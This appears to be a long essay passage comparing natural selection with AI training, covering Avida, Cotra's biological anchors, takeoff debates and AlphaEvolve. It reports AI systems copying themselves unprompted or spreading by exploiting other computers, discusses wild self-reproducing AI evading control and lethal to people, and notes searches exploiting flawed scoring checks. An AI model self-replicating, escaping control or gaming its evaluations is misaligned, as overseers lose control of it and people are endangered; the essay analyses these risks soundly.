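In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used the exactness of computers to study how evolution builds complex features. They used Avida, software in which small computer programs (not neural networks) copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time. Programs that copy themselves faster leave more descendants, without anyone ranking them or picking the parents.

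Each population started with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions, which could copy themselves but do nothing else. Copying produced an average of 0.225 mutations per program. A program ran faster if it could perform any of nine logical operations on strings of bits. The easiest operations doubled its speed, while the hardest, EQU, made it 32 times as fast. EQU outputs a 1 wherever two strings match. The shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write had 19 instructions.

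EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations within about 16,000 generations. In another 50 populations, the researchers rewarded EQU but none of the simpler operations, and it never evolved, even though these populations tested more variants on average (about 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million). As in the string-guessing game, rewarding partial progress mattered more than the number of variants tested.

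No single simpler operation was essential. When Lenski and colleagues stopped rewarding one or two of them at a time, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations. The simpler operations apparently provided many routes to EQU.

The complete records of one population show that the line leading to the first program with EQU contained 111 steps at which a program differed from its parent. Of these, 45 increased fitness, 48 did not change it and 18 reduced it. The last step before EQU was one of the most harmful, cutting fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed only that mutation in the first program with EQU, EQU disappeared, so the harmful change had been necessary.

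Biologists can rarely do such an experiment on a natural species, because the intermediate forms are extinct. The experiment also shows that a search that always rejects harmful changes can miss good solutions. The program with the harmful mutation survived long enough to have the right descendant, partly because selection in Avida, as in nature, is imperfect.

Avida is fast because its organisms need so few steps to reproduce. The original program copied itself in 189 steps of its own code, and an entire run of thousands of generations took about 11 billion. Even if each step took a thousand operations on a real processor, a whole run would take about 10^13 operations, roughly one hundred-billionth of what Carlsmith's estimate implies for one human life.

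### Ellen's argument about evolution in the world

Everything so far concerns searches that people set up and control. Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, argues in *Deconfusing AI and evolution* that a different kind of evolution could happen among AI systems in the physical world, and that it would be neither slow nor blind. His argument is about fully autonomous AI, meaning systems that can maintain and reproduce themselves without people. It has four main steps:

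1. Hardware wears out, so such a system has to keep making new parts. It contains many variants of what Ellen calls code, by which he means any stable pattern that affects the world, including the physical layout of a chip.
2. Some variants are better than others at causing their own survival and copying, so they become more common. This holds even for a single system under central control, because it consists of many parts.
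3. The variation isn't blind. The system learns, and learning produces new code that is much more likely to work than a random copying error.
4. The process isn't slow. Computers can send code to existing machines within seconds, without waiting for a new generation, and factories can make new parts quickly.

Ellen concludes that selection would favour whatever the machines need, which would eventually be lethal for people, within "at most hundreds of years".

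The formulas for genes don't set a speed limit for software, because they assume that new versions arise by rare errors and pass only from parents to offspring. Readers objected that computers already copy software perfectly, but this addresses only part of the argument, because Ellen expects most new code to come from learning.

The second step is weaker, because an advantage has to last and be large enough to outweigh chance. Ellen says that anyone who denies this evolution has to assume that none of quadrillions of variants ever has any advantage, but he also stresses that advantages change with circumstances. A single copy of the sickle-cell gene protects people against malaria, while two copies cause a serious disease, and where there is no malaria the gene is only a disadvantage. If the value of code changed as easily, selection would often reverse direction, and useful changes would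 accumulate more slowly.

The fourth step covers copying but not testing. Code that evolves in the world, like an animal, doesn't need a simulated environment, but this also means its tests run in real time. A new piece of software may reach a million machines in a minute, but if it affects how long the machines last, its advantage will take years to show.

Ellen doesn't calculate a rate, which he told a reader was beyond his expertise. The formula for how genes spread gives a rough range. A version with a 1% advantage takes about 2,760 rounds of copying to spread through a population of a million. That is 46 minutes if a round takes a second, about seven and a half years if it takes a day, and nearly 14,000 years if each round has to wait for hardware that is replaced every five years.

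To support his figure of hundreds of years, Ellen points to energy use. If it keeps growing at its historical rate, he says, waste heat will make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. But this calculation involves no variation or selection, so it doesn't help to estimate the speed of evolution.

Who does the selecting also affects whether such evolution would be blind. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish between breeder scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, and ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Ellen's argument requires an ecosystem scenario. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, argues that today's AI is still in a breeder scenario. His example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that repeatedly rewrites its own code. Tests written by people largely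 determine which versions produce new ones, even though the process looks like free evolution.

Boudry accepts that AI systems that reproduced in the wild would be hard to eradicate, since those best at avoiding control would survive. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because people write most new viruses, while Ellen is concerned with systems that improve their own code.

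Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that the move to an ecosystem could be close. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or spread by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that these abilities did not come from evolution. For evolution to occur, the copies would also have to differ in heritable ways that affect how often they get copied. Müller and colleagues don't estimate how fast this would happen either, and they advise caution about any claim on timing.

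## How much computation did evolution use, and is it the right yardstick for AI?

By the best-known estimate, animal nervous systems have performed about 10^41 FLOP since the first neurons appeared. That is roughly 200 trillion times the computation used to train Grok 4, the largest AI training run with a usable published estimate. The evolutionary total is a poor guide to how much computation AI needs, because most of that computation took place in worms. It works better as a rough upper bound, but it would be too low if evolution was very lucky or if simulating the environment takes much more computation than simulating brains.

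### Adding up the nervous systems

Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to work out when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation. She based her forecast on several quantities from biology, which she called anchors. Her evolution anchor multiplies three numbers:

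1. Nearly all animals have neurons, so neurons probably appeared around the time that animals split from other complex life, some 600 million years ago. That is about 2 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounds to 10^16.
2. Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms, are alive today. She assumes that 10^21 small animals were alive at any time.
3. The best-studied nematode has about 7,500 synapses, the connections between neurons. She allows each animal 10^4 FLOP per second.

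Together the animals do 10^25 FLOP per second, and over 10^16 seconds this comes to 10^41 FLOP.

Human brains hardly affect the total. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP per second do 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, nearly as much as the worms in Cotra's estimate, but there have been billions of people for only about two centuries. Insects may matter more. Biologists often estimate that about 10^19 insects are alive, and a fruit fly's brain has some 50 million synapses. If the average insect has a tenth as many, and each synapse does one FLOP per second, insects do five times as much computation as the worms. An error of a factor of five makes little difference, since Cotra's own range of uncertainty covers many orders of magnitude.

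### The lifetime and genome anchors

Cotra's lifetime anchor is the computation in one human life, about 10^24 FLOP (see the section on speed and precision). She expected AI to need about a thousand times more, partly because AI systems learn from far more data than people do. The 2020 language model GPT-3, for example, was trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. She also thought that if 10^24 FLOP were enough, some company would already have trained such a system, so she raised her median to about 10^28.

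The genome anchor starts from the 750 megabytes of information in human DNA. It treats each byte as one weight of a model that runs at 10^16 FLOP per second, ten times Cotra's figure for the brain. It also assumes that a training example lasts about five years, because natural selection acted on how animals fared over long stretches of life. Each example takes about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so Cotra's median of 3 × 10^33 FLOP is enough for nearly two billion examples, or two to three per weight.

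She was sceptical of this anchor too, partly because a mouse has about as much DNA as a person. The same reasoning also implied that developers in 2020 could have spent about $2 million to train a model that picks up a new video game in minutes, but nobody had such a model.

She put most of her confidence in three other estimates, based on ordinary neural networks with about 3 × 10^14 weights. They differ in how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. The table compares her medians with the computation used to train Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated that computation at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in September 2025.

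| Estimate | Median FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4 | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 20 | 5% |
| Neural network, feedback within minutes | 10^31 | 20,000 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 6 million | 10% |
| Neural network, feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 60 million | 30% |
| Neural network, feedback after about a year | 10^38 | 200 billion | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 200 trillion | 10% |

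She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that even evolution's total computation wouldn't be enough with 2020 methods. So she used the evolution anchor mainly as a soft upper bound, an amount that would very probably be enough.

### Fourteen orders of magnitude

Grok 4's training used as much computation as the worms in Cotra's estimate do in 50 seconds. Cotra made the same comparison in 2020 with AlphaStar, a program that played the video game StarCraft, and got less than one second. If AI needed as much computation as evolution used for each ability, AlphaStar would have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals, and Grok 4 would have been hardly any better. But Grok 4 can write working programs and solve difficult mathematics problems, so the gap between its training computation and evolution's doesn't measure how far AI still has to go.

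It also doesn't show that gradient descent is 200 trillion times as efficient as natural selection, because Grok 4 learned from text written by people, whose brains had already evolved. A fair comparison would have to start without any human data.

Newer models may have used more computation than Grok 4, but even a run 100 times larger would fall 12 orders of magnitude short of 10^41 FLOP. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander cites Epoch's estimate that training computation grows 3.6-fold per year. At that rate, it would take about 26 years from Grok 4 to reach 10^41 FLOP. Energy would almost certainly run out first. At an H100 chip's efficiency of about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, 10^41 FLOP would take as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in 13,000 years.

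### The cost of a world

The anchor doesn't include the computation needed to simulate the environment in which animals evolved. Cotra expected simulating an environment to take much less computation than running the agents in it. That is clearly true of text and probably true of many games, but it's much less clear for a rerun of evolution.

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collected attempts to estimate the missing computation, which is what simulating the environment would require. The forecaster Nuño Sempere suggested comparing this with the computer game Minecraft, which runs on hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, and with a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere, which used about 4 × 10^13 FLOP per second. Running either throughout animal evolution would increase the total computation by at most a few trillionths.

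But one game of Minecraft can't hold 10^21 animals. If every worm needed its own world of that quality, the total would rise to 5 × 10^48 FLOP. If the animals instead shared one world that used as much computation as their brains, that would be enough for a Minecraft-quality simulation of every 25 square metres of the Earth's surface. This seems adequate for bodies and terrain, though perhaps not for diseases or chemistry. At the extreme, the blog post *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* proposes simulating life at the level of molecules. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that this would take about 10^60 FLOP, even at an unrealistically low one FLOP per second for each atom.

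So the answer depends on the simplest environment in which intelligence could evolve, and nobody knows what that is. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to identify it but gave up.

Ahuja and Schmidt had more success with a limit based on energy, which Ege Erdil had proposed. Landauer's principle in physics sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing one bit of information. Erdil used it to convert the energy that the Earth receives from the sun into a maximum number of operations, then made large deductions, partly because living things are far less efficient than the physical limit. He arrived at 10^45 FLOP for a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical limit with the efficiency of the human brain and got 6 × 10^40 FLOP. With the efficiency of the whole body, they got 2 × 10^40.

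Both results are close to Cotra's figure, which mildly supports the part of her estimate based on worms. But they are little help in estimating the computation needed to simulate the environment, because simulating a process can take far more energy than the process itself.

### Was evolution lucky?

Any species that asks how hard it is to evolve intelligence must live on a planet where intelligence evolved. This is an *observation selection effect*, meaning that observers' existence restricts what they can observe. If intelligence arose on only one planet in 10^20, that planet's inhabitants would still find that it had arisen on theirs. A rerun of evolution would then almost always fail to produce intelligence, so 10^41 FLOP would cover only one attempt, and 10^20 attempts would take 10^61 FLOP.

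Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) gives several reasons to think this problem is less serious than it looks. One is that some of the abilities that make up intelligence evolved more than once. Octopuses and crows solve problems well, although the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans, more than 500 million years ago, had at most a very simple brain. Observers will always find that intelligence evolved in their own lineage, but not necessarily in others, so if these abilities were extremely unlikely to evolve, we wouldn't expect to see them in separate lineages. This evidence doesn't apply to abilities that only humans have, such as full language.

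Luck in the early history of life matters less because engineers who build neural networks don't have to repeat the origin of the first cell, however unlikely it may have been. Only unlikely steps in the evolution of brains would make the anchor too low.

One long search can also be far more effective than many short ones. Suppose intelligence requires six unlikely steps in a row, each of which would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all six grows with the sixth power of the time available, so doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. A simulation would have to run only about 2,200 times as long to make success 10^20 times as likely, or about 5 million times as long if there were three steps instead of six.

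Erdil combined reasoning of this kind with the economist Robin Hanson's model of how often advanced civilisations arise. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, he concluded that the correction is probably no more than six orders of magnitude, which would raise the anchor to 10^47 FLOP. He also gave an argument for making no correction. In Hanson's model, the unlikely steps are evenly spaced on average, which would put the last one about 300 million years ago. Erdil argues that the abilities relevant to general intelligence all appeared in the past 10 million years, so none was likely to be one of those steps. This argument is weak because the spacing is only an average and because learning and memory are far older than 10 million years.

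Philosophers also disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. Some hold that our existence is evidence that observers are common, which cancels the selection effect, while others reject that inference. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the objection fails completely or partly, depending on which view is right.

### Computation that had nothing to do with intelligence

Cotra's total of 10^41 FLOP may be much too high because it includes the nervous activity of animals such as worms. Natural selection favoured traits that helped worms survive and reproduce, and most of their nervous activity contributed nothing to human intelligence. Counting only the human line since its split from chimpanzees, an effective population of 10,000 with brains running at 10^15 FLOP per second for 6.5 million years does about 2 × 10^33 FLOP, or one part in 50 million of Cotra's total. This is too low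 an estimate for evolving human intelligence, since apes already had excellent brains, but the answer clearly depends heavily on which animals we count. Selection also extracted far less information from each animal's life than backpropagation extracts from a training example.

Cotra accepts much of this. She notes that a population's size depends on how many animals its environment can support, not on how many a search needs, and that engineers could score variants less noisily than nature does. She left the anchor at 10^41 partly to make up for omitting factors such as the chemistry inside very simple animals.

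Yudkowsky rejects biological anchors altogether in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He argues that they also use computation in completely different ways, and that we take comparisons of computation seriously only because we understand less about it.

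His other main argument is that new ideas move AI research in jumps, from methods that resemble blind evolution towards methods that resemble a child learning. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the necessary computation every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that, if progress worked like that, someone using 2006 methods could have reached professional level at Go with only 8 to 16 times as much computation as AlphaGo used. He considers that absurd, because the old methods would have failed with any realistic amount of computation.

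### The replies, and what Cotra changed

Scott Alexander's earlier review, *Biological Anchors* (2022), collects several replies. Shulman argued that growth in computing power has driven most progress in AI, partly because researchers find new methods once they have the computers to try them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had advised Cotra, cited chess, where a team with modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship using about one-fiftieth of the winner's computation. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of far more than 1,000. But he added that software matters more if the goal is to play as well as the programs of 2015, because no practical amount of computing power would have brought the old software to that level.

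Christiano's second point, which supports Yudkowsky, is that a bad method needs more and more computation relative to a good one as the task gets harder. Guess and check fell behind selection in this way as the hidden string got longer. So we can't estimate how much computation AI needs by dividing 10^41 FLOP by a fixed factor for the superiority of gradients.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, defended the forecast in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) by distinguishing an upper bound from a precise estimate. An upper bound only has to describe a method that would work, even if no one builds AI that way, and a better method would bring AI sooner. This seems right. Yudkowsky's objections are strong against using the evolution anchor to predict how much computation AI will need, but they don't undermine its use as an upper bound. The main threats to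 the bound are the computation needed to simulate an environment and the possibility that evolution was lucky, because either could mean that 10^41 FLOP wouldn't be enough.

Cotra's original forecast gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052. In 2022 she moved that date to 2040, largely because she had come to think training with quick feedback might be enough. This view moved her further from the evolution anchor, which assumes that AI must acquire abilities that natural selection developed over whole lifetimes. Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, proposed cutting the evolution anchor's weight from 10% to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient.

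Her biggest error was underestimating algorithmic progress. According to Alexander's 2026 follow-up, she assumed that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch later put the figure at 3 times. He also reports that keeping only the anchor based on a brain-sized network with feedback after hours or days barely changes her results. The evolution anchor therefore had little effect on the forecast, despite the amount of argument it attracted.

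### The genomic bottleneck

Whether evolution is the right yardstick also depends on which biological process AI training resembles. Neuroscientist Anthony Zador's *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019) addresses this by comparing the genome's capacity with the information needed to list the brain's connections. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons and at least 10^14 connections. Naming one neuron out of 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so a complete list of connections would take at least 3.7 × 10^15 bits. The genome holds about 6 × 10^9 bits, roughly 600,000 times too few to store that list.

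A nematode's genome could easily hold a list of its neural connections. The worm has 302 neurons, so each of its 7,500 connections takes about 8 bits to specify. That comes to roughly 60,000 bits, and the genome holds 200 million. The wiring is in fact much the same from one worm to the next.

Zador concludes that the human genome must contain compact rules for growing a brain instead of a wiring diagram. He calls this constraint the *genomic bottleneck* and suggests that it helped evolution by forcing it to find general rules. Such rules let many animals walk or hunt soon after birth, with hardly any time to learn. An artificial network starts from random weights, so in Zador's view its training has to do the work of both evolution and learning.

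The bottleneck is weak evidence for the genome anchor. Evolution only had to find 750 megabytes, but a short answer can still take a long time to find, as the 100-bit string showed. Cotra reached her figure of 3 × 10^33 by assuming that a search through genome-like rules would be about as efficient as ordinary network training, and she concedes that gradients might not work at all in such a search. Much of the genome also builds things other than brains, and Alexander mentions a Japanese plant whose genome is 50 times as large as ours.

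The weights of a large language model also take up far more space than a genome. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up as much space as 1,300 human genomes. By that measure, weights are more like synapses, which change during a lifetime.

### Evolution, a lifetime or something in between

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, prefers the comparison with a human lifetime. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he distinguishes an inner algorithm, which does a task such as playing Pac-Man, from an outer algorithm, which edits the inner one until it does the task well. The analogy he argues against treats the brain as the inner algorithm and evolution as the outer one, which suggests that AI will emerge from a huge automated search that nobody understands.

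Byrnes thinks it is better to compare the genome to the code that people write, including the network's learning rule, and a lifetime of learning to running that code to train a network. Evolution then corresponds to the researchers who wrote the code, perhaps with a small automated search to adjust a few settings. One reason to expect the search to be small is that it can't test many candidates if each has to learn for a long time before anyone can judge it. Pope also notes that developers spend very little of their computation on such searches.

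Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, compares pretraining with evolution instead. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called pretraining "crappy evolution". A newborn zebra can run within minutes because evolution has prepared its brain. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they train a network to imitate text from the internet, which gives it a usable starting point for further learning. Karpathy doesn't claim that the two processes work alike. Pretraining fills a model with facts, which a genome has no room for, but he thinks it also builds general mechanisms for learning from whatever the model reads next.

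The amount of training data somewhat supports him. BitNet, the two-billion-weight model, trained on four trillion tokens, which is more than 1,300 lifetimes of reading by Cotra's conversion. Training that needs so much experience can't be much like one childhood, so it probably makes up for something that children inherit. But the way the network learns supports Byrnes, because gradient descent keeps adjusting one network, while evolution discards each brain and passes on only genes.

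Each comparison gives a very different yardstick. If training is like a lifetime, the raw figure is 10^24 FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 500 times that much. On that view, if people can learn something that AI can't, they must have a better learning algorithm, better data or innate abilities, because developers have already used more than enough computation.

If pretraining is a substitute for evolution, 10^41 FLOP is the computation needed to do the same job from scratch. Training on text reduces that amount by an unknown factor, because text records much of what evolved brains worked out. The reduction should be largest for language and mathematics, and smallest for skills that people rarely write down, such as balancing. Evolution's total would then be more relevant to a robot than to a chatbot, though a robot can also learn from recordings of people.

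On Byrnes's view, no amount of training computation corresponds to evolution, because researchers do evolution's work of finding a learning algorithm. Even 100,000 of them, thinking day and night for ten years, would use only about 3 × 10^28 FLOP in their brains. The important question is then how soon they will find a good enough algorithm, and we can't answer it by counting worms. The clearest evidence for his view would be a hand-designed system that started from random weights and learned as much as an adult knows from about one lifetime of experience.

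## Does faster search mean that AI will soon overtake people?

A simple argument leads from the speed of computers to an early date for superhuman AI:

1. Natural selection produced human intelligence by a crude search, using random changes and no foresight.
2. Digital search makes and tests changes much faster and more precisely.
3. Digital search will therefore pass human ability in a tiny fraction of the time that evolution took.

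AI may soon overtake people, but faster search doesn't imply that it will. The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more careful version of the argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He argued that if blind evolution could produce human-level intelligence, people should be able to produce it "before long", by which he meant within centuries. Shortening that estimate to years requires comparing the speed of evolutionary search with that of biological evolution, so the case for an early date depends on whether that comparison is meaningful.

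### What a faster search still needs

The first premise is true. It shows that a search without a designer can produce minds like ours but, because of the observation selection effect, not that such a search usually succeeds.

The second premise holds for single rounds of search, but a digital round tests far less than a human generation does. Cotra estimates that all the nervous systems in animal evolution performed 10^41 FLOP of computation. Ten million H100 chips at full speed would need about 300 billion years to match that, roughly 500 times as long as evolution took. Anyone who expects a quick result is therefore assuming that a vastly smaller search will be enough. This is quite plausible, since gradient descent has achieved so much with far less computation, but it makes the argument depend much more on how small the search can be than on how fast each round runs.

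A faster search still needs a good measure of fitness. The rules of Go determine who has won, but nobody can write a program that reliably scores how well a system runs a company or advises a patient over ten years. Engineers have to use a substitute measure, and a faster search finds its flaws sooner. For example, if a program checks whether a curve stays below a limit by testing 1,000 points along it, a search can get full marks with a curve that exceeds the limit between those points.

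Physical experiments limit the gain in another way. Suppose 90% of the time spent developing a drug is thinking and computing, and 10% is waiting for cells to grow and patients to recover. If a computer does the thinking and computing a million times faster, the whole project is only about ten times faster. A good simulation could replace some of the waiting, but somebody has to build it and check it against real patients first. The same calculation applies to AI research, because researchers have to train networks to find out whether their ideas work, and training takes chips and time.

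### The rapid rise of humans

A better argument for sudden progress is based on human history rather than computer speed. In the last 1% or so of animal evolution, after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, human brains grew to about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and people went from living like other apes to building spacecraft.

In *Surprised by Brains* (2008), Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a modest improvement in a mind's design can enormously increase what it can do. Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects something similar in AI, which he called the "sharp left turn" in a 2022 essay. Human brains evolved for problems such as finding food and getting along with neighbours, yet they can also do physics. Soares thinks an AI system's abilities could likewise extend to many new fields at once. He worries most that the methods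 developers use to keep the system safe won't extend as far.

Pope replies that the rise of humans had a cause that AI training doesn't share. In his view, evolution had already produced excellent learners, but almost everything each generation learned was lost. Progress sped up sharply once culture let people pass more of it on. He estimates that a brain making two updates per second makes about 1.2 billion of them in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if people passed on only a ten-thousandth of what they had learned, Pope calculates, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

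AI developers don't throw away learning on that scale, because they put most of their computation into training one large model and keep the weights. They usually start the next large model from scratch, but Pope points out that each one uses far more computation than the last. If each uses ten times as much, all the earlier models together used only 11% as much as the newest, so reusing their training would hardly help. He still thinks AI progress could speed up sharply, for example if AI systems did AI research, but he doesn't think human evolution is evidence for it.

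The number of updates is a weak basis for comparison, because nobody knows how much one brain update achieves compared with one generation of selection. The timing of human progress is better evidence for Pope's argument. Farming began about 12,000 years, or 480 generations, ago. By Worden's limit, selection could have added at most 60 bytes of useful information to the genome since then, and even a limit a thousand times higher would allow only 60 kilobytes. Almost all the progress from the first farms to spacecraft must therefore have come from accumulated knowledge.

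However, culture needed a brain that could support it. Chimpanzees also learn from one another, but they accumulate very little knowledge from one generation to the next. Some fairly small genetic change probably let humans accumulate much more, and an AI system might cross a similar threshold, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

Today's language models also have a version of the bottleneck. A model may spend hours working out how a company's software fits together, then lose that knowledge when the session ends unless it has saved notes or its developers train on the record. If developers found an efficient way to combine what millions of copies learn on the job, the models' abilities could rise quickly. If Pope's reasoning is right, the jump would be smaller than the human one, because developers already keep the results of pretraining, where models do most of their learning.

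In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano attributed the rise of humans to a change in what selection favoured. He argued that evolution wasn't mainly selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, do science or accumulate culture, so simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could remain unused for millions of years. Similarly, dog breeders who selected only for coat colour for centuries and then switched to running speed would see speed rise suddenly. AI developers want useful systems from the start, so Christiano expects them to find such simple changes early, which would make progress smoother.

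AI developers' aim is less consistent than this suggests, since training selects for predicting text and for scores on checkable tasks. It may have neglected abilities that neither target rewards, such as learning on the job, as much as evolution neglected chimpanzees' ability to develop technology. Smooth progress could also still be very fast. Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Doubling now takes more than two decades.

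These explanations concern brain design, the survival of knowledge and the target of selection, not how many variants evolution could test per year. Human history is also a single case. It makes a jump in AI ability plausible, but we can't use it to predict when one would happen.

### AlphaEvolve

Evolutionary search has had its clearest recent successes with computer programs instead of network weights. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to write the mutations. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describe how it works:

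1. A person supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidate solutions.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them in a prompt.
3. Language models read the prompt and propose changes to the code. A fast Gemini model supplies many ideas, and a more powerful one supplies better ones.
4. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
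5. Good programs go into a database, and the next round draws its parents from there.

The database also has to preserve variety, or descendants of one early success would take over. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve can do this with separate populations called "islands". It can also take a program's length and complexity into account, so an unusual program can survive alongside a higher-scoring one.

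Random changes to the text of a program nearly always break it. A language model has learned from a huge amount of code, so its changes are much more likely to produce a program that runs and to have a sensible purpose, and one mutation can alter several parts of a program together. AlphaEvolve still relies on variation and selection, but its language models guide the variation with knowledge of code they gained through gradient descent, so the process is very different from natural selection.

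AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method since 1969 had used 49. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that across 54 sizes of matrix, AlphaEvolve matched the best known method in 38 cases and beat it in 14. Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, where it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and found a better one in about 20%.

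Many of the improvements are small. Báo Gia Lai's *AlphaEvolve của Google DeepMind vừa phá 5 kỷ lục về số Ramsey*, a Vietnamese news report, says that AlphaEvolve raised the lower limits for five Ramsey numbers by one each. One of them, R(3,13), is the smallest number of guests at which any party must include either three people who all know each other or 13 who are all strangers to each other. Mathematicians knew that this number was at least 60, and AlphaEvolve raised that limit to 61.

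All these problems suit evolutionary search because a computer can check an answer quickly and objectively. Other problems take much more preparation. Google DeepMind set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A faster search would have shortened their waits between experiments, but they would still have had to work out which constraints and rewards to use.

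### Successors in 2026

AlphaProof Nexus, also from Google DeepMind, is probably the most impressive successor with measured results. It writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Perlavisión's *De Google DeepMind, llega una IA para las matemáticas*, a Cuban news report, says that the system uses evolutionary algorithms to control many AI agents running in parallel. Lean only accepts or rejects a finished proof, but the agents also score hypotheses along the way, so the search can reward partial progress.

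The system solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős (2.5%) and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences (9%). Critics said that several of the solutions were already in the literature or answered reworded versions of the problems, and that people had to supervise the translation into Lean. These success rates are low, but no earlier evolutionary method could have tried hundreds of research problems unless someone wrote a program specially for each one.

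*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, August 2026) shows more precisely how much evolution contributed. The number of operations needed to multiply two very large n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n^ω, and mathematicians had proved that ω is below 2.371339. Lowering this limit means solving a difficult optimisation problem. Dupont and colleagues first used gradient descent, which let them increase the number of adjustable parameters from about 25,000 to 7 million and lowered the limit by about 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then improved the optimisation program, which brought the total reduction to 0.000162.

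So gradient descent provided about 60% of the gain, and AlphaEvolve provided the remaining 40% by improving a program that used gradients. AlphaEvolve also found the 48-multiplication method by evolving parts of a gradient-based search.

Other groups have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. So the approach doesn't seem to require anything only Google has.

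### Does AI speed up its own development?

Gemini writes AlphaEvolve's mutations, and AlphaEvolve has made Gemini faster to train. By Google's own figures, AlphaEvolve sped up one *kernel*, a small program that performs a basic operation on a chip, by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Google says AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule work in its data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) adds that the system helped design the company's next AI chips and took two days to improve the rules for managing fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months.

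Both numbers for Gemini's training can be right only if the kernel originally took up about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%. The 1% saving is also small compared with normal progress. Epoch estimates that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and at that rate developers gain 1% in a little over three days.

Other systems can achieve larger gains on a single kernel. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that Meta's system sped up programs in production by 1.5 to 2 times and cut development time from weeks to hours. But the chip limits how much a kernel can improve, since a kernel that already runs at 50% of the chip's top speed can't get more than twice as fast.

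*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a stricter test for self-improvement. Over a series of systems, each has to help build one that is better at making improvements, meaning that the new system needs less work for the same gain or gets a bigger gain from the same resources. Google DeepMind hasn't published a measurement of this kind for AlphaEvolve. Faster progress alone wouldn't pass the test, because a field can also speed up by adding people and computers while each improvement takes more work.

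Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI progress would keep accelerating even if nobody added researchers or chips. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*, and it depends on a loop with three links:

1. More research effort makes algorithms more efficient, so developers need less computation to reach the same ability.
2. More efficient algorithms lead to more capable models.
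3. More capable models add to the research effort.

Each link's strength measures how much a change at one end changes the other. If the product of the three strengths is above 1, progress accelerates by itself. If it is below 1, AI still speeds up research, but progress would gradually slow without more people and chips.

Cunningham and colleagues set the strength of the first link at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many tests into one score. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient raises the score by about 6.5 points. The loop's strength therefore reaches 1 if each extra point raises research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

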